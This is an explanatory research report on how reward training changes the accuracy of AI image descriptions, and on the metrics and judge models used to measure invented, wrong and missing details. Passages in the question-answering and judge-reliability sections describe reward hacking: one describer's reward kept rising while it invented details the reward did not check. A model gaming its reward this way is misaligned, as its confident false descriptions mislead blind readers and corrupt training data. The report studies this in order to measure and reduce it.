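# Factual accuracy of image descriptions written by models trained with reinforcement learning

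## How image describers are trained by reward, and the ways a description can be wrong

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text in reply. When asked to describe an image, it acts as an image describer. Older papers call descriptions captions, a word still used in the names of methods and datasets and for the short texts people write under pictures. Developers first train a describer to imitate captions written by people or stronger models. Increasingly, they then add reinforcement learning, in which the describer writes several descriptions of one image, a procedure gives each a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring descriptions more likely. Depending on what the reward measures, this training can make descriptions more accurate, but it can also lead the describer to invent details, get them wrong or leave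 them out.

A photograph of a kitchen might contain eight facts that matter: there is a stove, a sink, a window and a cat; the cat is on the counter; there are cups; there are two of them; and they are red. A describer writes, "A stove, a sink, two blue cups and a kettle." The sentence is fluent, and a reader who cannot see the photograph would find nothing odd in it.

### From pixels to words

Current image describers have three parts: an image encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers (vectors), a connector that converts those vectors into a form a language model can take in, and the language model, which writes the text. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) documents a widely used open model whose encoder splits the image into patches at steps of 14 pixels and computes features for them. The connector is a small two-layer network that the Qwen developers call a merger. According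 to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it compresses each two-by-two block of features into a single visual token, with the same dimensions as the vectors that represent pieces of text inside the language model. At the Qwen2.5-VL settings, one visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a photograph of 1,120 by 840 pixels becomes 1,200 tokens. These enter the language model's context alongside the text (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

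From there the language model works as it would on text alone. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token given the image, the request and what it has written so far. Each word is therefore influenced by both the picture and what usually follows in text. After "a stove, a sink", for example, the word "kettle" is fairly probable whether or not the kitchen has one. Grounding is the degree to which the model's words depend on the image rather than on what is usual in text, and the three-part design does not guarantee it.

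### Imitating written captions

Supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage, uses pairs of an image x and a written caption y. The model reads the image and the first tokens of the caption, and the training checks what probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss to be reduced is

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x),

summed over the tokens of the caption. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.05 adds 3.0. The training then adjusts the model's parameters so that the sum falls. Large models go through several stages of this general kind. Qwen3-VL's training starts by adjusting the merger alone, on about 67 billion tokens that include image-caption pairs, then adjusts all three parts together on about a trillion tokens of mixed material. Reinforcement learning comes at the very end.

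Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CCCaption* that human captions are often incomplete and sometimes wrong, and a model that learns to imitate them well also learns these faults. Supervised training also creates a mismatch, which Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) set out to remove in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. During training the model always continues correct text written by someone else, but in use it continues its own text, mistakes included, so one error can lead to the next. The loss also doesn't distinguish factual errors from other improbable tokens. Writing "blue" where the caption has "red" may be penalized no more than an unexpected preposition.

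### One step of reward training

Reinforcement learning scores whole descriptions that the model itself has written. Tang and colleagues write the aim as an expected reward,

J(θ) = E[R(x, ŷ)], with ŷ drawn from π_θ(· | x).

Here θ is the model's parameters, π_θ is the probability distribution it assigns over possible descriptions, ŷ is a description sampled from that distribution, and R is the reward. The average is taken over images and the descriptions the model would write for them. R can come from a formula that compares wordings or from a judge, a second model that scores the description or checks its claims.

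A judge returns only a number, which doesn't show how to change the model's parameters. Rennie and colleagues handled this with an old algorithm, REINFORCE, which treats the sampled description as if it were a reference caption and multiplies the resulting adjustment by the reward. A reward of 0.8 therefore raises a description's probability more than a reward of 0.2 does. Learning is noisy when both rewards raise the probability, so in practice researchers subtract a baseline b from the reward R and multiply the adjustment by R − b instead. If b does not depend on the sampled description, subtracting it leaves the average direction of the adjustment unchanged and can reduce the noise.

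The 2016 paper's own contribution was its choice of baseline. Besides sampling a description at random, the model also writes its greedy output, the one it gets by taking the most probable word at every step. The weight is then

R(ŷ) − R(ŷ_greedy).

If the greedy description scores 0.5, a sample that scores 0.8 gets a weight of +0.3 and its words become more likely. A sample that scores 0.4 gets a weight of −0.1 and its words become less likely. The method is called "self-critical" because it compares each sample with the model's own greedy description, so it doesn't need another network to estimate how good a description should be.

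Recent work mostly uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training language models on mathematics. Its baseline is the average of a group. The model writes several descriptions of the same image, and each receives an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in the group and std is their standard deviation. Suppose four descriptions of the kitchen score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, so the deviations are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their squares average 0.05, and the square root of that is about 0.224. (This divides by the size of the group, the version written out in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025).) The advantages come to about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training raises the probability of the third and fourth descriptions and lowers that of the first and second, with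 a cap on how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability. Then the cycle repeats with other images.

Because advantages are relative, rewards of 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 would have given the same four advantages. If all four descriptions contain the invented kettle, and the reward deducts the same amount from each for it, the deduction cancels out and the model learns nothing about kettles from that update. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) discusses. The standard version also applies one advantage to the whole text, which *FIPO* (2026) describes as uniform credit for every step, whatever that step contributed. So if "A stove, a sink, two blue cups and a kettle" is the best description in its group, "kettle" is reinforced as much as "stove". The model can learn to treat the two differently only over many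 groups, and only if descriptions with invented objects score lower on average than those without.

*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this same loop to image descriptions. Settings differ considerably between projects. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs for each mathematical question, while *RefCaptioner* (2026), a video describer, samples six per prompt and keeps its image encoder frozen. Training with a frozen encoder can change which details the model writes down and how it words them, but not what the encoder extracts from the picture.

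Many versions also include a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty compares the trained model's word probabilities with those of a reference model, usually the same model before reward training, and penalizes the trained model for moving away from them. Earlier methods subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly into the training objective. For each token, Shao and colleagues estimate it as q/p − log(q/p) − 1, where p is the trained model's probability and q is the starting model's. If the two agree, the term is zero. If training has raised the probability of "kettle" from 0.1 to 0.4, the term is 0.25 + 1.39 − 1, or about 0.64. They multiply the term by a coefficient of 0.04.

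The penalty limits reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, by keeping the model near its starting point. Its strength is chosen by judgment or trial and error. *RefCaptioner* uses a coefficient of 0.005, while *SafeCap* (2026), which also trains on a reward for descriptions, uses no KL penalty in its main runs. The penalty does not check whether a description is true. If the starting model tended to mention kettles in kitchens that had none, the penalty would discourage it from unlearning that habit just as it would discourage it from learning a new one.

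### Additions, alterations and omissions

To assess how reward training affects accuracy, we have to break a description into claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false of the image. The kitchen description makes six claims: there is a stove, there is a sink, there are cups, there are two of them, they are blue, and there is a kettle. The kettle is an addition, a claim about something absent from the image. "Blue" is an alteration, a false claim about something that is present. The window, the cat and the cat's place on the counter are omissions, salient facts that the description leaves out. Hallucination covers additions and alterations, that is, any claim the image does not support.

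Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) use nearly the same categories in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. In their examples, a model fabricates when it describes a family picture in an empty frame, misinterprets when it mistakes a cleaning product for shampoo or confuses "6mg" with "8mg", and omits when it describes a medication without mentioning the warning label. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, instead separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. In their example of a chest of drawers, describing a mirror on top is intrinsic because there is plainly no mirror there, while describing letters inside the closed drawers is extrinsic. Both count as additions in this report, since the image supports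 neither.

Hu and colleagues check a description against a list of reference facts and mark each fact as supported, contradicted or missing. They label sentences that match nothing on the list as generic. A remark about a calm and pleasant atmosphere is typical, but correct details that the list lacks also get this label. In any scheme, some errors can be classified in more than one way. If a description puts a dog on the counter instead of a cat, this could count as an altered cat, or as an added dog and an omitted cat.

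From claims it is a short step to two ratios. Tang and colleagues define them with sets: let B(x) be the facts of the image and B(y) the claims of the description. Then

correctness = |B(x) ∩ B(y)| / |B(y)|

completeness = |B(x) ∩ B(y)| / |B(x)|

Correctness is the share of the description's claims that are true, which other fields call precision. Completeness, or recall, is the share of the relevant facts that the description states. Four of the kitchen description's six claims are true, and they cover four of the eight relevant facts. An addition lowers only correctness, an omission lowers completeness, and an alteration lowers both. Calling the red cups "blue", for example, makes a false claim and also leaves out their real color.

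B(x) is the difficult part, because no list of the facts about a real image is ever complete. A real kitchen also has floor tiles, a power socket and a shadow under the table. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the full set as something that nobody can observe or enumerate in practice. The eight kitchen facts were selected as relevant. In actual studies, the selection usually comes from a set of questions about the image or from a reference caption, which is a description written by a person or a strong model and used to judge other descriptions.

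### What the descriptions are for

One large use is alternative text, the written description of an image that a screen reader speaks aloud to blind and low-vision people. Software now generates it automatically on Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn and in Microsoft Office (American Foundation for the Blind, 2025). People also photograph their surroundings and ask an app what is there. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users, and more than 45% said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label. The errors these users met most often were omissions, such as a missing brand name or ingredient. In the same study, the best of four models recognized 98% of products in clear photographs and 75% in photographs with flaws such as blur or bad framing.

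Readers in this position usually cannot compare the text with the picture. One participant in the interview study *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught a wrong measurement only through prior knowledge of the subject. The errors readers miss tend to be plausible. The DAISY Consortium's *AI Generated Image Description Myths Tested* mentions a service that placed a plant in a garden when the image showed no garden. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used an app built on GPT-4o, now an old model. The descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 22.2% of the answers to follow-up questions were incorrect. Some of these errors were small but serious, such as 100mg instead of 200mg. Participants still rated the app as trustworthy, at 3.76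 out of 5. Evidence of disagreement does affect trust. When Chen and colleagues showed 15 blind and low-vision users where several descriptions of the same image differed, the users identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as they did with a single description.

The other large use of image descriptions is as training data. The Qwen team, for example, trained Qwen3-VL on web image captions rewritten by a specially tuned model. Nobody reads through millions of captions, so mistakes stay in the data. Image generators also learn from such text, and *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that they inherit its miscounted objects and invented attributes.

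Which mistakes matter most depends on what the data is for. *Moving Alphabet* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained video generators on synthetic clips of letters moving on a black background, where every fact was known and the captions could be corrupted in controlled ways. False claims did more damage than missing ones, and under moderate corruption, later training on clean captions recovered at most 55% of the lost image accuracy. *CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found a compatible result with real images. It trained models on descriptions from ten different describers and held everything else fixed. Precision predicted how well image generators performed, while coverage was the better predictor for models that answer questions about images. However, its coverage measure counts a fact as covered even when the description gets it wrong, and ten describers is a small sample for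 a regression.

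## Counting false and missing claims in a description

Correctness and completeness are simple fractions, but computing them requires counting claims, which is usually done by a program when there are thousands of descriptions. These programs take different inputs (object labels, a reference caption, the image itself, a list of questions), so they can find different errors. As a result, the description "A stove, a sink, two blue cups and a kettle" gets very different scores from different programs.

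### Objects from a fixed list

The best-known early measure counts only objects. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, named it CHAIR, for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has a version per object and a version per sentence:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

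"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" includes an example in which a model described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image had no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is not in the image, so CHAIRᵢ is 0.33. The description's only sentence contains an error, so CHAIRₛ is 1.

The images come from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators outlined and labeled 80 kinds of objects. The annotators also wrote short captions. A program splits the description into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks each word up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles compounds separately so that "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog. Any object the program finds in the description that isn't among those known to be in the image counts as hallucinated.

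The program needs both the labels and the human captions to decide what is in the image. The labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, which people writing captions simply call "table". With labels alone, the program would count a correct mention of a coffee table as an error. Captions, however, often leave out objects that are plainly visible. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone produced hallucination rates that were too high.

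CHAIR finds no error in the kitchen description. Sinks and cups are on the list, and both are in the picture. Kettles are not on the list, so the program skips the word. Blue is not an object, so CHAIR does not count the alteration either. It also does not count omissions, such as the cat. If the describer had invented a microwave, which is one of the 80 kinds, CHAIRₛ would have been 1.

The per-sentence version also tends to rise with length if the whole text counts as one unit, which is a problem for today's long descriptions. Suppose each mentioned object has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. A description with three objects then has a 14% chance of containing at least one false object, and a description with fifteen has a 54% chance. Training that makes descriptions longer can therefore raise CHAIRₛ even if each object is as likely to be real as before.

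### Checking every claim

Newer measures do without the fixed list. A language model splits the description into claims, a vision-language model checks each claim against the image, and a language model matches the claims to a list of reference facts. For the kitchen this gives a correctness of 4/6, or 0.67, and a completeness of 4/8, or 0.50. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, the harmonic mean:

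F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) = 0.57

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a description that leaves out nearly everything scores low even if the little it mentions is correct.

The result depends on how finely the first model splits the text. If it treats "two blue cups" as a single claim, the same description has four claims, two of them true, and correctness drops from 0.67 to 0.50.

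*Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) defines a correctness score called factuality. GPT-4o splits the description into claims and judges each one using both the image and a reference caption. If it finds T true and F false claims, factuality is T / (T + F). Later papers call this a CapMAS score, after the system for correcting descriptions that the same paper introduced.

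To test the score, the researchers took detailed human captions and made three corrupted copies of each. One copy had an invented object, one had altered attributes and one had altered relations, such as a feather flying below a cat instead of above it. The clean captions scored highest, at 62.8 out of 100. Altered attributes lowered the score to 60.9, invented objects to 52.3 and altered relations to 51.9. By contrast, CIDEr, a measure of word overlap with human captions, scored the captions with altered relations slightly higher than the clean ones.

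But it is hard to believe that more than a third of the claims in careful human captions are false. Lee and colleagues attribute the low figure to GPT-4o's limited understanding of images. The score is therefore better for ranking descriptions than for estimating what share of their claims is true. The score also fell by only 1.9 points for altered attributes, which suggests that errors like the blue cups may barely lower it.

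Even a perfect measure of correctness would favor models that say little. In the same study, Idefics2-8B, a small model that had learned in training to give short answers, scored 85.2 for factuality, well above GPT-4V's 78.6. But it scored 13.4 for coverage, the paper's measure of completeness, compared with GPT-4V's 52.6.

DCScore, from Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, puts both sides into one number. Let P be the claims in the description and P_true those that GPT-4o confirms when it looks at the image. Let O be the facts in a reference caption, which human experts split by hand, and Q the claims that match one of those facts. Then

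precision = |P_true| / |P|

recall = (|Q| + |P_true \ Q|) / (|O| + |P_true \ Q|)

where P_true \ Q stands for true claims that the reference caption lacks. They appear both above and below the line, so a true extra raises recall. Suppose the kitchen description also mentioned the floor tiles and a power socket, both real but not among the eight reference facts. Precision would go from 4/6 to 6/8, and recall from 4/8 to 6/10.

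This is fairer to a describer that notices more than the person who wrote the reference, but it also gives credit for trivia. If the kitchen description included twelve more true but unimportant details, it would reach a precision of 16/18 and a recall of 16/20 even though it still left out the cat.

Remarks such as "the scene feels calm" need a separate rule, because it isn't obvious that they are claims about the image. DCScore uses a language model to label each claim as descriptive or not, then averages the F1 over all claims with the F1 over the descriptive ones. b-CapScore, the measure introduced in *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), is stricter. It counts a claim as correct only if it is true and a person could physically point to the thing it refers to, so remarks about mood lower precision even when most viewers would agree with them.

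DeCapBench, the benchmark that goes with DCScore, consists of 400 images with very detailed human captions. When Ye, Zeng and colleagues used short MSCOCO-style captions as references instead, the correlation between DCScore and human ratings fell from 0.66 to 0.55.

Lu and colleagues ran both benchmarks on recent models in 2026, and the results are below. VCap is their own image description model. CapRL is an image description model trained with a reward for how well another model can answer questions from its descriptions.

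| Describer | CapMAS factuality | CapMAS coverage | DeCapBench precision | DeCapBench recall | DCScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0 | 73.9 | 86.3 | 60.1 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.4 | 72.0 | 83.8 | 56.6 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.3 | 71.3 | 82.7 | 55.6 | 65.7 |
| CapRL | 63.8 | 69.5 | 75.9 | 50.1 | 59.5 |
| VCap (second round) | 86.4 | 74.2 | 86.4 | 60.9 | 70.4 |

On DeCapBench, omissions lower these models' scores more than false claims do. None exceeds 61% recall, even with credit for true extra details. Scores are comparable only within one paper. Ye, Saveris and colleagues also computed DCScore for two of these models and ranked them in the opposite order, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.8 and GPT-5.4 at 66.5.

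### One attribute at a time

A model can read signs well but count objects badly, and a single score may not show this. *What Is a Good Caption?* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents CAPability, a benchmark that gives descriptions of still images separate scores for nine attributes, including object category, number, color, spatial relation, camera angle and visible text.

Because nobody can list everything in an image, one study annotated only one element per image and used close to 1,000 images for each attribute. For objects, three models listed everything they could find, another model merged the lists, and human annotators confirmed or rejected one object drawn at random from the result. With enough images, the random picks should represent the full contents.

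GPT-4 Turbo then compares the description with the annotated element and returns one of three verdicts. The description gets it right (positive), gets it wrong (negative) or doesn't mention it (miss). From these come

precision = positive / (all − miss)

recall = positive / all

hit rate = (all − miss) / all

so that recall is precision times hit rate. GPT-4o, for example, had a precision of 67.4% on object numbers, but a hit rate of only 44.5%, which gives a recall of 30.0%. In other words, its descriptions gave the right number for 30% of the images, a wrong one for 14.5%, and none at all for the remaining 55.5%. A low recall on its own would not have revealed that silence was the main cause.

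The verdict is negative if the annotated element in the kitchen is the color of the cups, positive if it is their number, and a miss if it is the cat's position on the counter. Annotators only label what is in the image, so no annotation will concern the kettle. An invented object can therefore leave every CAPability score unchanged, and "precision" here means accuracy about things that are present. In the object category, mentioning any object counts as a hit, so a description that mentions other objects but leaves out the annotated one is scored as wrong rather than as a miss.

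Counting is still difficult for newer models. According to *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview has an F1 of 96.8 for visible text and 83.3 for object category, but 62.8 for spatial relations and 48.5 for number.

Liu, Xie and colleagues also turned their annotations into direct questions about the images, and found that models could often correctly answer questions about details they had left out of their descriptions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 25% of the questions it answered correctly concerned elements that its own description had omitted or got wrong. For Qwen2-VL-72B, the figure was about 43%. An omission is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to recognize something. Training could also make descriptions more complete without improving the model's vision, by getting it to include more of what it can already recognize.

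The 2026 benchmark *CAPEval* uses fewer images than CAPability but annotates each one far more fully. For each of 300 images, an annotator wrote a long caption that had to cover every visible element, copy any text word for word and avoid speculation. A second annotator reviewed the caption, and the researchers then split it into a checklist of single statements in eight categories and verified each one by hand. If a description leaves out both the cat and the window, the checklist can reveal both omissions, whereas CAPability would test for one of them at most.

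### Listing the differences from a reference

A reference caption can also help find possible errors, which are then checked against the image. *ClaimDiff-RL* does this in a diagnostic test with 160 images, each with a human-written reference. A judge (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) first compares the description with the reference and lists three types of difference: contradictions, claims made only in the description, and facts stated only in the reference. It then checks the first two types against the image. A claim counts as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it.

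With the eight kitchen facts as the reference, the judge would list "blue" as contradicting "red", the kettle as an extra, and the window, the cat and the cat's position as missing. Neither "blue" nor the kettle matches the image, so the description has two hallucinations and three missing facts. If it had also mentioned the real floor tiles, the judge would have found them in the image and not counted them as a hallucination. The wrong color counts once here, but it lowers both correctness and completeness when they are computed as ratios.

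The test reports the average number of hallucinations and the average number of missing facts per image. If a model avoids errors by writing less, its count of missing facts will rise. The counts don't adjust for length, so two false claims among six give the same result as two among sixty. A claim counts as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it, so the test doesn't penalize claims that the image can neither confirm nor refute, such as one about letters inside a closed drawer.

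What the judge finds depends heavily on the reference. When the judge assessed one trained describer without the human captions, the average number of hallucinations it reported fell from 1.52 to 0.97 per image, and the number of missing facts from 0.80 to 0.44. The paper's explanation is that without a second text to compare, the judge thinks of fewer things to check. By the same reasoning, it is less likely to examine anything that the reference itself leaves out. (Human experts who audited about 300 of the judge's labels agreed with 87% of them.)

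### Answering questions from the description alone

Some measures test whether the description can replace the image, rather than looking for errors. In *Prism* (2024), one model describes the image and a second model, which sees only the text, answers questions about the image. If only the describing model changes, differences in the answers reflect how much information each description carries. Lee and colleagues' coverage score works the same way, using 19,899 multiple-choice questions, about 50 per image.

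Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, built a larger test, with 33,027 questions about 657 images, including ordinary photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes a robot might encounter. To remove questions that a model could answer from general knowledge, they gave each one to a text-only model ten times without the image or a description, and discarded those it got right more often than chance. Descriptions lose a good deal of information by this test. Even strong proprietary models lost 9.2% to 16.4% of their score when the questions were answered from their descriptions instead of the images.

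The answering model may also choose "Cannot answer from the caption", except on yes/no questions. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and "cannot answer" scores 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of ordinary options. For example, if a question about the color of red cups has four options, a description that calls the cups red earns 1, one that calls them blue earns 0, and one that leaves out the color earns 0.30.

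Yang and colleagues chose this rule so that saying less would be better than misleading the reader, and it works when the describer is certain to be wrong. But a describer with a chance p of getting the color right scores p on average by naming one, which is more than the 0.30 for leaving it out whenever p is above 0.30. A describer can therefore raise its score by adding details that are false more often than they are true.

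The invented kettle lowers the score only if one of the questions is about it. The benchmark includes a category of questions about hallucination for ordinary photographs, but its writers could not anticipate every false detail a description might contain.

This happened to a describer that Tang and colleagues tracked during training with a reward for answering questions. Its reward kept rising in the later stages while its correctness dropped markedly. They think the model learned to cover what the questions covered and invented details elsewhere, where the reward didn't penalize errors. There is also a hint of this in the table above, where CapRL's coverage is within two points of Qwen3-VL-8B's but its factuality is 12.5 points lower. The two started from different base models, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone, but it shows that a coverage score reveals little about errors.

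### Contests between two descriptions

The other approach that doesn't count errors is to ask which of two descriptions is better. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, first had people grade single descriptions from 1 to 5. The grades agreed poorly, because most descriptions covered the main content and annotators couldn't say exactly how good each one was. They then had annotators compare pairs of anonymous descriptions instead, and collected 6,522 votes on descriptions by 14 models and by people.

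Voters were instructed to consider precision and informativeness, to penalize hallucinations strictly, and to prefer the shorter text if two were of similar quality and one was noticeably too long. Different annotators who judged the same 400 pairs agreed 78% of the time. The researchers attribute the disagreement mostly to differing views on which parts of an image deserve emphasis.

To turn votes into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for tournaments. It assigns each competitor a strength s and sets the probability that A beats B at

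1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

If A's strength is one unit above B's, A should win about 73% of the time. An automated version replaces the voters with a judge that compares a new describer's outputs on 600 samples with those of three baseline models. Each win scores +1, each tie 0 and each loss −1, so a negative total means the describer lost more often than it won.

Accuracy is only one of the things readers consider when they vote for a description. In one contest between descriptions of a painted mural, voters preferred the one that described "a spiritual figure" to the one that described "a woman". Both were accurate, but the first was more informative. A richer, better-written description can also win despite a false claim if voters forgive the error or don't notice it.

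Ye, Saveris and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with three rewards, for correctness, coverage of a reference caption and language quality. Its automated CapArena score rose from −34.0 to −12.0, and its DCScore from 43.3 to 52.0. When they repeated the training without the correctness reward, the CapArena score was almost the same, at −13.8, but DCScore fell to 41.2, below the original 43.3. DCScore combines precision and recall, so we can't tell from it exactly how many more false claims the second model made. Still, the two trained models would have seemed about equally good to anyone who looked only at the CapArena contests.

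Contests between descriptions and tests that use them to answer questions can also give opposite results. CapRL-3B scored 12.6 points higher than its base model on CaptionQA but 16.6 points lower on CapArena, and its descriptions were about three times as long. Long lists of details do worse with readers, or at least with the judges standing in for them, even when the details help another model answer questions.

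More recent instructions for judges are meant to limit the comparison to facts. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) instructs the judge to penalize objects that are absent from the image, to imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired person, and to ignore style and length. The judge still returns only A, B or a tie, with a short reason, so the win rate doesn't count false claims.

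### Marking the false words themselves

Checking every claim with a second model takes a lot of computation. Flagging doubtful words using signals from the describing model itself would take less, and Lee and colleagues tested how well this works for objects. They collected long descriptions by LLaVA-NeXT, a 2024 model, used GPT-4 to pick out objects that might be false, and had people label each one as real or hallucinated. They then compared four detectors.

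| Detector | What it uses | AUROC | Real objects flagged when it catches 95% of false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Probability the describer gave to the word | 57.5 | 95.1% |
| Object detector | A separate model that locates objects | 61.5 | 95.7% |
| Consistency | How many of 40 new descriptions mention the object | 73.5 | 75.6% |
| Isolation | The describer's answer to "Is there a … in the photo?" | 81.4 | 71.7% |

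AUROC is the probability, in percent, that the detector rates a randomly chosen false object as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 50. The isolation method does fairly well on this measure, but to catch 95% of the false objects it also has to flag 72% of the real ones, so it can't be used to delete errors automatically.

The confidence and consistency methods did worst late in the text, and beyond the 192nd token neither could distinguish false objects from real ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that as a description grows, the model writing it relies more on its own words and less on the image. This would explain why the model's confidence no longer helps identify false objects, and why an invented kettle might reappear in most new descriptions. The consistency method gives each object a suspicion score of −log(t/40), where t is the number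 of descriptions, out of 40, that mention it. A kettle in 36 of them would score only 0.11, compared with 1.39 for an object in ten.

Asking about each object separately removes the surrounding text, and whole claims can be checked the same way. In the correction system from the same paper, a language model splits a description into claims, a vision-language model judges each claim true or false on its own, and the language model rewrites the description accordingly. When LLaVA-NeXT-7B checked its own descriptions, factuality rose from 59.9 to 72.2 and coverage fell from 47.9 to 46.9.

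## How reliable the measurements are, and how to show that training caused a change

Nearly all of these measures rely on a judge model to decide whether a claim is true. If a model's hallucination count falls after reward training, its descriptions may have become more accurate, the judge may be missing more of its errors, or the test may have too few images to tell whether accuracy changed. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to know how often judges are right, and whether they are equally accurate on descriptions written before and after training.

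### Checking judges against people

In *ClaimDiff-RL*, human experts checked about 300 labels by the judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from roughly 100 descriptions and upheld 87% of the labels. The margin of error is about four percentage points, or a little more because labels from the same description are not independent. The experts checked only what the judge had reported, not the errors it missed, so the 87% does not measure what share of errors the judge catches.

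A much larger human study by Lu and colleagues had a less favorable result. For each of 500 images, a judge (Qwen3-VL-235B) compared descriptions by five models and listed the facts each one left out and the claims inconsistent with the image. An automatic filter removed obvious mistakes from these lists, and people labeled what remained. They confirmed 44% of the inconsistencies (3,101 of 7,099) and 59% of the omissions.

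| Describer | Inconsistencies flagged | Confirmed by people | Share confirmed | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCap (second round) | 993 | 494 | 50% | 1,511 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 1,429 | 442 | 31% | 497 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,459 | 576 | 39% | 446 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,851 | 996 | 54% | 372 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1,367 | 593 | 43% | 351 |

VCap made the fewest errors according to the judge's list, but Seed 2.0 Pro made the fewest that people confirmed. Multiplying every count by 44% would not correct the ranking, because the share of listed errors that people confirmed ranges from 31% to 54% depending on which model wrote the description.

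A description can be wrong even when the annotators rejected the judge's allegation, because they first checked whether the judge's own statement about the image was true. Suppose the judge flags the kitchen description with "the cups are green, but the description says blue", and the cups are red. The annotators reject the allegation, although "blue" is still wrong. Some of the unconfirmed 56% are therefore real errors that the judge described badly. The annotators also could not confirm any allegation about objects too blurred or hidden to make out.

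The two audits are hard to compare because they used different judges and different kinds of reference captions. People wrote the captions in the first audit and other models wrote them in the second, so the second judge's input had errors in both the references and the descriptions being judged. Neither figure can be assumed to hold for a new judge or a new set of models writing the descriptions.

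The annotators in the VCap study also ranked the five descriptions of each image, with no ties allowed. The reward used to train VCap agreed with their order on 61.1% of pairs, which Lu and colleagues compare with 50% for random guessing. But they counted a tie in the reward as agreement. If a reward ties on a share t of the pairs and guesses on the rest, it agrees with people on

t + (1 − t)/2

of them. With ties on 22% of pairs, that already comes to 61%, so the figure means little without the share of ties. The reward also ranked VCap's descriptions at 1.46 on average, where 1 is best, while people put them at 2.27. A gap in this direction is what one would expect if training had exploited the reward, though inconsistency among the annotators would also pull their average toward the middle rank of 3.

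### When two judges read the same description

*ClaimDiff-RL* also had GPT-5.2 grade the 480 descriptions that Gemini graded, which came from three describers and covered 160 images. The Spearman correlation between the two judges' counts was 0.537 for hallucinations and 0.334 for missing facts. A correlation of 1 means that the judges put the descriptions in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. Judges apparently agree more on which stated claims are false than on which unstated facts were worth including. Even a perfect correlation would not mean that the counts match, since one judge could find twice as many errors as the other in every description.

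Without the human reference captions, the correlations dropped to 0.377 and 0.284. This favors using references, but some of the extra agreement may arise because both judges read the same incomplete list of things to look for.

Giving the judge a reference also changes the counts. For the same model, the judge counted 1.52 hallucinations per description with the reference and 0.97 without it, though its instructions also changed. Without a reference, it was told to split the description into claims and make its own list of important facts. A study that graded the old model with a reference and the new model without one could therefore report a 36% drop in hallucinations even if both models hallucinated equally often.

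A judge's accuracy can change even when its instructions stay the same, and this problem is harder to avoid. In the same comparison, the two judges' assessments of hallucinations correlated at 0.651 for the describer trained only with supervised fine-tuning, but at 0.459 and 0.452 for the two describers trained with rewards. The paper's explanation is that reward training removed the obvious errors and left subtle ones. The correlation may also have fallen because descriptions with fewer errors differ less from one another, which lowers a correlation by itself, or because training against Gemini produced errors that Gemini in particular overlooks.

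*HalDec-Bench* (2026), a test of models that detect hallucinations, supports the idea that better describers make errors that are harder to catch. The detectors did relatively poorly on hallucinations by GPT-4o, Gemini 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5-mini tended to do worse as a detector when the describer had a higher score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. The language model inside the detectors also gave hallucinated sentences a higher probability than correct ones.

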